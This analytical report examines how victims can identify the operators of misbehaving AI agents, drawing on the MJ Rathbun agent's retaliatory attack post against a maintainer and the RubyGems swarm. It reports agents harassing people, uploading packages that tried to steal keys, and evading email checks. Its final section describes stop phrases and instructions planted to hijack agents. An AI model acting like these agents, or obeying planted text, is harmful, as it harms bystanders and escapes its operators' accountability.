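American courts let a claimant sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to find out who Doe is. Shambaugh would probably do this in a state court, because federal courts generally hear defamation suits only between citizens of different states, and it is hard to show that the parties are from different states when nobody knows where the defendant lives.

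He would first subpoena GitHub for the account's email address, any payment details, and the network addresses used to sign in. A network address usually identifies an internet provider, so he would then subpoena that provider for the name of the customer who was using the address at the time. Federal law requires a cable company to warn the customer before it gives the name to a private litigant. The customer may only be the person who pays the household's bill, not the person who ran the agent.

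The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets email and hosting companies give private litigants a customer's name and connection records, but not the contents of messages. So Shambaugh could learn who opened the agent's email account, but not read its emails. It is less clear whether the Act protects the prompts that a model provider stores. Once he identified the operator, he could demand the logs from them directly.

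A maintainer in another country could ask an American federal court for the same records under section 1782, a federal statute, to use in a case at home. Copyright owners, unlike people claiming defamation, can get a subpoena from a court clerk without filing a lawsuit, which is much quicker. Twitter used this process in 2023 to demand that GitHub identify a user who had posted Twitter's source code.

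### The tests for unmasking a speaker

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so most American courts examine a claim before they allow a subpoena for the speaker's name. Without this check, a company could file a weak suit just to find out who had criticised it. Many courts follow one of two state decisions, *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (New Jersey, 2001) and *Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005).

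| Requirement | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Try to tell the speaker, for example on the message board where the statement appeared, and allow time to object | The same |
| Evidence | Quote the exact statements and offer enough evidence on every element to win if nobody contradicted it | Offer enough evidence to justify a trial on every element within the claimant's control |
| Balancing | The court also weighs the speaker's anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name | No separate weighing |

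Under *Cahill*, a public figure doesn't have to prove actual malice at this stage, because it is very hard to show what an unidentified person knew. Shambaugh, as a private person, would need to prove negligence instead, but a court would probably excuse him from proving it in full for the same reason.

Shambaugh would have more trouble with the other elements. Dendrite, a software company, failed to unmask a critic because it couldn't show that his messages had harmed it, and Shambaugh hasn't reported losing a job or money. Cahill, a town councillor, failed because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the remarks about his "character flaws" and "mental deterioration" as statements of fact. The agent's line about Shambaugh's insecurity is uncomfortably similar to those remarks. His best chance would be to quote the hallucinated details he has mentioned and prove that they were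 false and damaging.

GitHub is based in San Francisco, so a California court might have to enforce the subpoena. Under *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), California requires initial evidence for each element of the claim, but courts usually don't have to weigh the plaintiff's need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity. If Shambaugh sued in another state and the operator defeated the subpoena because Shambaugh lacked that evidence, Shambaugh could have to pay the operator's legal costs.

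The natural place to post a court notice to the operator would be the agent's GitHub pages. But the operator had told the agent to watch for comments there and answer them without asking, so the first reply might well come from the agent.

It is also debatable whose anonymity the court would be protecting. An operator who claims a speaker's right to remain anonymous would have trouble also claiming that they never read the post. But a court would have to rule on the subpoena before it knew whether a person had directed the agent, so it would probably apply the usual test. That seems right, since otherwise a claimant could avoid the test by alleging that an agent wrote the criticism.

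### What the host must do

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous person put Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for offensive T-shirts posted on AOL, and he received many abusive calls. The court held that AOL was immune even after Zeran had repeatedly complained to it. GitHub would very likely have the same protection for the attack post.

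Winning a case against the operator might not get the post removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over Yelp reviews, but the California Supreme Court held that she couldn't use it to force Yelp, which wasn't a party to her suit, to remove them. Even if Section 230 makes a host immune, it doesn't stop a court from ordering the host to hand over a user's records to help identify the operator.

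An operator might try to claim the immunity too, since it also covers users who pass on other people's material, by arguing that the model provider supplied the words. That argument is weak in this case because, under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating material is its provider, and the operator set up the agent, gave it a personality file and told it to blog.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the target more help. A host must let anyone report content they believe is illegal. It must decide on each report diligently and tell the person the result. If it ignores a report that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination, it can lose its protection from liability. Larger platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions. These duties help most against an obvious falsehood, such as an invented criminal conviction. The attack on Shambaugh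 mixed real benchmarks with guesses about his motives, so a host could reasonably say it couldn't tell whether the post was illegal.

The Act doesn't give the target a right to the author's name. It requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names and contact details before the traders can sell to consumers, but GitHub doesn't have to collect them from someone who uploads code or a blog. English law ties a website's liability more closely to whether the author can be identified. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it didn't write the statement, but it can lose that defence if the claimant can't identify the author and the website doesn't respond properly to a complaint.

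### The companies behind MJ Rathbun

GitHub hosted the agent's code and its blog. None of the companies involved appears to have said publicly what records it kept about this agent, so the table lists what such services usually keep.

| Company | Likely record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Sign-up email and network addresses | Neither has to include a real name |
| The agent's email provider | Network addresses, perhaps a recovery phone number | The operator may have given false details |
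| X, if the agent used it to join Moltbook | Sign-up details and network addresses | The account didn't need to be verified |
| Model providers | Billing details and perhaps the text of calls | Shambaugh doesn't know which companies to ask |
| A cloud company, if the operator rented the virtual machine | Billing details | It may have run on the operator's own computer |
| The operator's internet provider | The subscriber's name and address | It may have deleted the record by then |

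A model provider's billing records could identify the operator, but the operator reported using several providers. Shambaugh could subpoena each large provider and ask it to search for the post's text, but a court might refuse such a broad request. If the operator had bought access through a reseller, the provider might know only the reseller. A locally run model would leave no billing record with a provider.

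Shambaugh similarly writes that the large AI companies' safety filters can make their own models refuse a request but do nothing about open models on personal computers. He also calls the agent "untraceable", which is probably too strong. Even if the model runs at home, the agent has to connect to GitHub to publish anything. Unless the operator uses a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) or a rented server, the connection would come from their home, and GitHub's records could lead there. A hobbyist who takes no precautions may therefore be the easiest operator to trace, as long as the target can get a subpoena before the records disappear.

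### RubyGems and an unclaimed swarm

A large company's agents can also act without anyone knowing whose they are. In May 2026, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a service where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. RubyGems closed registration for four days. The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible. The security company Socket found that some of the packages collected council papers from three London boroughs. Anyone could already read those papers online, and Socket couldn't settle on an explanation.

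The attribution came four months later, on 11 September. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, worked from the public packages. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, which is weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose such a name. But the agents also used the same retrieval methods as a group that had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Packages from a later wave in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki group. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence, which seems right because it would be much harder to fake than a name.

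OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. According to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a spokesperson said the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This may describe the tasks fairly, but it leaves out the researchers' finding that the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys while carrying them out. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded. It also couldn't determine from its own investigation whether AI agents had made the packages, so it would have struggled to name the operator.

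Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison thought OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet. The first is plausible given the amount of data. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

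The wiki case somewhat supports the second possibility. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network browsed the wiki on 21 June and that the agents stopped editing it the next day, so somebody at the company had probably noticed. OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question, to be described in publications. That might explain why nobody told the people affected, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about RubyGems.

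Outside researchers can't always identify an operator. The research company Transluce later found agents trying to break into Canadian and American government websites with methods that researchers had earlier attributed to OpenAI. 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reports that Transluce couldn't link these attempts to OpenAI with enough confidence. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has cited the RubyGems attack in a suit against OpenAI, which nobody could have done in May, before the operator could be named.

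### How an agent identifier would work

Several researchers have proposed that agents carry an identifier, so that a victim wouldn't have to work out afterwards who the operator was. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system an ID, linked to information that people dealing with it can look up. A model's name would not be enough, because thousands of operators use the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible.

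In practice this could work in four steps:

1. The operator proves who they are to an issuer, such as a bank, a government agency or a platform.
2. The issuer gives the agent a credential, a digitally signed statement that a verified operator stands behind it.
3. The agent's software presents the credential when it opens an account or publishes something, and the platform checks the signature.
4. If someone complains, the platform or issuer can contact the operator, or reveal the name if a court orders it.

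*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build much of this from existing technology. It extends OAuth, the system that lets someone give an app access to their Google account without sharing the password. The agent would present one token identifying the user, another describing the agent, and a third stating what the user had authorised it to do. The third token could be useful evidence in a dispute, but permission to "publish blog posts" would not show whether anyone had ordered an attack.

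Websites have also begun to check signatures from automated visitors. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme promoted by the network company Cloudflare, an agent signs its requests and the website checks the signature against a published key. A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the key, but it identifies a person only if someone has separately checked who holds it. Shambaugh's demand that anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun post a unique key to its account had the same limitation.

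The American standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes work on agent identity. A NIST concept paper from that month discusses how organisations could identify their agents, control what they may do and record their actions. The paper is mainly about agents inside organisations. Such standards might help a company find its own agents in its logs faster than OpenAI did, but they do little to help a volunteer who receives a message from an unknown hobbyist's agent.

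### Privacy and lawful anonymity

A registry of operators would reveal who runs each agent, and people can have good reasons to hide that. A whistleblower might publish documents through an agent, or a dissident might use one to run a news site. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so an American law requiring a public name on everything an agent publishes would face a serious constitutional challenge.

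South Korea's experience shows the risk of collecting names on a large scale. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, attackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, partly because there was little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. A registry limited to agents would be smaller, but it would attract similar attacks.

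A less intrusive system could keep the operator's name confidential, roughly as American drone rules do. Most drones must broadcast an identification number that people nearby can receive, but only the aviation authority and others it authorises can match the number to an owner. An agent could similarly display a number and a working complaints address while the issuer kept the name. The issuer should have to apply a test like *Dendrite* before revealing the name. Otherwise, anyone annoyed by a truthful post could use the registry to identify its author.

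### Identifiers and self-hosted software

OpenClaw's code is public, so an operator could delete any part that attached an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that companies supplying computing power or online services could make an identifier a condition of use. For MJ Rathbun, GitHub is the obvious company to do this, because the agent needed an account there whatever model it used and wherever it ran.

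But GitHub would have to know that the account belonged to an agent. MJ Rathbun said so on its website, while HermeneuticMind on Wikipedia ignored warnings and hid its network address. An operator who didn't want to register could open an ordinary account and let the agent pass for a person. To prevent that, the platform would have to make every user prove they are human, which would burden the people the scheme is meant to protect. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for users to prove this without revealing their names, but an operator could obtain a credential honestly and then give it to an agent.

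An identifier would therefore work best against operators who are careless but not trying to hide. By Shambaugh's estimate, MJ Rathbun's operator was probably one of them. If GitHub had required a verified contact for accounts declared to be agents, the operator might well have provided one, and Shambaugh could have sent a complaint on the first day, though the operator could still have ignored it. Someone who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to skip registration.

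It would probably not have identified the RubyGems agents. They created many accounts by getting around the email confirmation, and had no reason to attach a credential to any of them. They also ran some of their code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, so requests from that code would have seemed to come from the site. Four months after the attack, outside researchers used the packages' names and contents to attribute them to OpenAI.

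## How platforms, projects and AI companies responded

A platform can remove a post or close an account without knowing who runs the account. After the attack on Shambaugh, GitHub was best placed to do this because it hosted the agent's account, code and blog.

### GitHub's terms and the agent's account

GitHub's *Terms of Service* allow an agent to have a "machine account", which is used only for automated tasks, but a human must set it up, accept the terms and provide a valid email address. That person is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions", even if other people also direct the machine. This version of the terms took effect on 27 April 2026, after the attack, but the rule on machine accounts is years older.

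Under GitHub's rules, MJ Rathbun's operator was responsible for the attack post. But GitHub doesn't require a real name for a free account, and its rule on machine accounts doesn't require owners to identify themselves publicly. On 12 February, the profile page of the agent's account, crabby-rathbun, listed the agent's specialties but didn't name an owner. A stranger could block the account or report it to GitHub.

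GitHub can remove content that breaks its policies, and by 2021 its *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibited harassing or abusing an individual. Whether one insulting blog post counts as harassment is debatable, since people also publish angry posts about maintainers. GitHub doesn't appear to have removed the post or suspended the account, and the agent kept submitting code for days.

The operator stopped the agent. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the agent's profile said it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator was deleting its virtual machine and a rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The deletion probably destroyed the best evidence of whether anyone had ordered the attack.

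When GitHub deletes an account, it also deletes the account's own repositories, which helps explain why Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account of an agent that had attacked him. Its repositories included the blog and the blog's edit history. But keeping the account also leaves the accusations online, where the hiring software he worries about could find them. GitHub could have avoided this by hiding the blog from the public and keeping a copy for him and any court.

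### New limits on pull requests

GitHub has done more to help maintainers turn away unwanted contributions. On 12 February, the day after the attack, it published *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, which argued that contributions had become easy to create but not to review. A day later, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced the first two controls. GitHub must have been building them before the attack, so they weren't a response to it.

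GitHub then made three more changes, described in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) and *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). Collaborators here are people a project has already given write access.

| Date in 2026 | What a project can now do | Likely effect on MJ Rathbun and Kai Gritun |
|---|---|---|
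| 13 February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from collaborators | Blocks both agents, along with every newcomer |
| 17 June | Cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open | Almost none |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | None on their pull requests |
| 6 August | Set the June cap for all of an organisation's repositories at once | Almost none |

The per-repository cap would have done little to stop either agent. MJ Rathbun needed only one pull request to start its dispute with matplotlib, and Kai Gritun spread its pull requests over so many repositories that most projects got just one. GitHub acknowledged in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that such a cap "does nothing" about someone who opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories, and it was still only "exploring" controls that would address this.

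In February GitHub promised that maintainers would soon be able to delete pull requests. By June it was preparing to let them archive pull requests instead, because some organisations can't legally delete such records. Archiving hides a pull request from the main list.

GitHub also plans to exempt contributors from the cap automatically if they have, for example, an old account or a merged pull request in the same repository. Kai Gritun would have qualified for the exemption in the 22 projects that had accepted its code. If Socket is right that the agent was farming reputation, the exemption would reward that practice.

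GitHub's evidence for the caps is mixed. It reports that the number of pull requests merged each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by June 2026. But somebody accepted each of those pull requests, so the increase is little evidence of how much junk projects received. Maintainers of two open-source projects, AutoGPT and Homebrew, gave more relevant evidence when they said the caps had made their queues manageable, though GitHub chose which maintainers to quote.

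GitHub acknowledged in February that restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it made the controls optional. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes a developer who called the February settings "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software). He wanted GitHub to detect pull requests from agents and let projects block only those. That would be fairer to newcomers, but it would miss agents that GitHub mistook for people.

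None of these controls could have stopped the attack post, which the agent published on its own site after Shambaugh had closed the pull request. They also have no effect on email. An older GitHub setting helps with email by letting programmers put a no-reply address on future commits, but they have to know about the setting, and addresses in old commits stay visible.

### Matplotlib's rule and similar ones

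Matplotlib had a rule against agents. An email by Golin (2026) quotes the rule as it read later that month. Contributors could not post AI-generated content "via automated tooling such as bots or agents", and the maintainers might ban offenders or report them to GitHub. Shambaugh applied the rule mildly and held off on a ban. He could enforce it so quickly only because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent.

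Matplotlib has since made its rule more specific. Its *Contributing guide* now prohibits agents from "directly interacting with the project", including by commenting on GitHub or in its forum. The project also asks contributors on the form for new pull requests whether they used AI. Maintainers will close any AI-generated pull request for a beginners' task, which was Shambaugh's reason for closing the agent's pull request in February. People may still use AI to understand the code or get ideas.

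A clearer rule might keep away an agent that reads it, and MJ Rathbun promised in its apology to read guidelines more carefully. But the agent attacked Shambaugh because he had enforced the rule, so a stricter one would give a similar agent the same reason to attack. Maintainers are left to recognise the agents, turn them away and deal with any retaliation.

Several other projects have similar rules. NumPy's *AI Policy* and SciPy's *AI Policy* prohibit agents from writing and submitting code autonomously. They also ask contributors not to let AI speak for them, because "if the developers want to chat with a chatbot, they can do so themselves". The scientific software project silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's and prohibits AI on easy tasks, because their value is in a person learning. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, bars agents as a security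 risk in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, which also gives maintainers a standard reply.

It is unclear how many of these rules responded to the attack, since projects were already writing AI policies before it. The timing suggests a stronger link at Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices. Twelve days after the attack, Golin sent an email calling a vote on copying matplotlib's rule almost word for word. One contributor objected that people who aren't native English speakers benefit from AI-written descriptions, and that letting an agent submit the change is "a next natural step". Golin replied that the rule already allowed help with language, but he refused to drop the ban on agents.

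Most popular projects seem to have no AI policy. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 with rules on AI contributions. Of those, 92 allowed AI help and 88 required a human in the loop, so most of the policies allow AI use as long as a person is responsible for it. They searched mainly contribution guides and dedicated policy files, so they may have missed rules kept elsewhere. They also counted 60 projects as requiring disclosure, but one of these, Electron, only encourages it.

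### The case for judging code on its merits

MJ Rathbun's demand that maintainers judge the code and not its author has respectable supporters. In its own policy, which Hora and Robbes quote, OpenClaw calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and asks only for transparency. The projects that accepted Kai Gritun's changes evidently found them useful, so a ban on agents means giving up some good code.

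Rejecting contributors who disclose that they are AI agents also discourages disclosure. MJ Rathbun's code might have received a full review if the agent had not said what it was, so an operator who wants code accepted has a reason to hide the agent.

heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* quotes OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, as calling anyone's first pull request a "victory for our society", whatever the quality of the code, because it turns a user into a builder. But this is a reason to welcome new people. Shambaugh had set the matplotlib task aside for them, so an agent that completes it takes the opportunity from one of them.

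The maintainers' main reply is that judging every submission on its merits would take unlimited volunteer time, because nobody knows whether code has merit until someone has reviewed it. webpack's *AI policy* warns of "extractive contributions", which take more effort to process than they are worth. In GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, a maintainer asks how much time to spend on something "that you didn't spend any time on". MJ Rathbun's change was tiny, but people still had to benchmark it on different machines to assess it.

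Even OpenClaw has had to limit spam among its pull requests. Vincent Koc, one of its maintainers, told GitHub that the project had built its own bots to fight it.

The other reply is that somebody has to be accountable for a change, which means answering questions about it and fixing it if it breaks something later. MJ Rathbun stopped work less than two weeks after it started, if its website is accurate, and its operator never gave a name. A project that had merged its code would have had nobody to ask. Human contributors disappear too, often after one pull request, so this argument is weaker than the one about time.

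Most policies compromise by accepting AI-written code if a named contributor has checked it and can explain it. That seems right, because it keeps most of the useful code and moves the first review from the volunteer to the person who wants the change. Shambaugh told the agent that the balance would shift as AI becomes more reliable. A reader of his blog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in bitcoin per pull request, so that operators would pay for the volunteers' time. But only agents that admitted to being agents would pay, and another reader wondered whether a determined agent might extort the money from someone.

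### Wikipedia after TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia already required approval for bots, and TomWikiAssist was blocked because it had none. On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors also adopted a broader rule that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2. Similarly, Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors.

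Editors may still use AI to copyedit their own writing, as long as the AI adds no content. They may also use it to translate articles into English if they know the original language well enough. The rule applies only to the English-language Wikipedia.

The new rule mainly helps editors afterwards, because they can now remove AI-written additions to existing articles without first showing that the facts are wrong. It would not have kept TomWikiAssist from editing, since the agent wrote new articles even though the older rule already covered them. It also doesn't cover a complaint on a talk page or a post on an outside blog, where TomWikiAssist criticised the editors.

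Agents that edit slowly are harder to deal with. The Wikipedian describes a discussion, begun in mid-February, in which more than 36 editors debated whether existing rules were enough. Some thought the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others pointed out that it was meant for programs that edit quickly and in bulk, while an agent can work at a person's pace.

In practice, Wikipedia editors treat an AI agent as an unapproved bot and block it once they recognise it. Volunteers do nearly all of this work. WikiProject AI Cleanup has maintained a guide to the signs of AI writing since 2023, and editors can delete obviously machine-written drafts without the usual review. The guide and the faster deletions save time, but someone still has to read each suspicious article first.

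### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw could reach thousands of operators at once by tightening its defaults, but it has loosened its default rule on messages. A stricter default might have delayed the attack post, though it would also have interrupted every operator more often. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't want those interruptions and would probably have turned them off.

Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, who thinks making OpenClaw safe is a lost cause because it is "only useful when it's dangerous". That is true of some uses, but this agent could still have found and fixed bugs if it had been required to ask before publishing a blog post.

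Meta now owns Moltbook, according to *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, an automated summary of Gizmodo's article on TomWikiAssist. In February, Moltbook's identity check required only an unverified X account. A stricter check would help people trace agents that misbehave on the site, but it wouldn't cover MJ Rathbun's attack, which was published on GitHub, or the emails the AI Village agents sent through Gmail.

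### The model providers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules that protect people who aren't their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit harassment, defamation, spam and impersonation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 also prohibits harassment, and it requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. That requirement is better suited to a company's help desk than to an agent's email to a stranger, because the stranger isn't a user.

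If MJ Rathbun was running on a model from either company when it wrote the attack, the post arguably broke that company's rules on harassment. A disclosure rule should cover messages like Elif's first email to Danjou, which didn't say that an AI had written it. The emails to Pike and the other programmers are harder to fit under either rule, since they were polite and the one to Pike was labelled as coming from an AI. A provider could call them spam, but it would have to decide how many thank-you notes an agent may send.

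No provider is publicly known to have warned or cut off an operator in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence that none did, because providers rarely discuss individual customers. Binksmith stopped the emails to strangers with an instruction to his agents, and MJ Rathbun's operator shut that agent down, so a provider didn't need to act in either case.

A provider would also have had trouble spotting the attack in advance, because each request looked ordinary and the operator used models from several companies. Closer monitoring would cost the provider money and reduce its customers' privacy, and it might block fair criticism. Responding quickly to complaints would be cheaper, but the person complaining would first have to know which model wrote the message.

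### Text meant to make an agent stop

Some volunteers tried to stop the agents directly. The test phrase that silenced TomWikiAssist comes from Anthropic, which publishes it so that developers can check how their software handles a refusal. The phrase gave Wikipedia's editors a few days of relief and inconvenienced only Jacobs, who apparently then changed the agent's code so that the phrase no longer worked.

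The phrase was less useful against MJ Rathbun. Two readers of Shambaugh's blog wrote that people had posted it all over the agent's GitHub pages, yet the agent kept submitting code and blogging. The phrase works only on Claude, so the agent may have been running on another company's model. Posting it there was most likely to affect bystanders who asked Claude to read those pages, perhaps including Shambaugh.

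Others planted instructions to try to take control of the agent. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post proposed telling such agents that their code would be merged only after they posted spam to their own blogs, sent bitcoin or switched themselves off. Switching an agent off would at least end the problem. The other ideas are worse, because tricking an agent into sending money is close to theft, and an agent that takes orders from strangers could be used against someone else.

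Providers could replace the test phrase with an official stop signal that all their models obey. A maintainer could then end an unwanted exchange without knowing which company's model was involved. But anyone could paste the signal into a public page to keep AI systems from reading that page, and an operator with a locally run model could ignore the signal.
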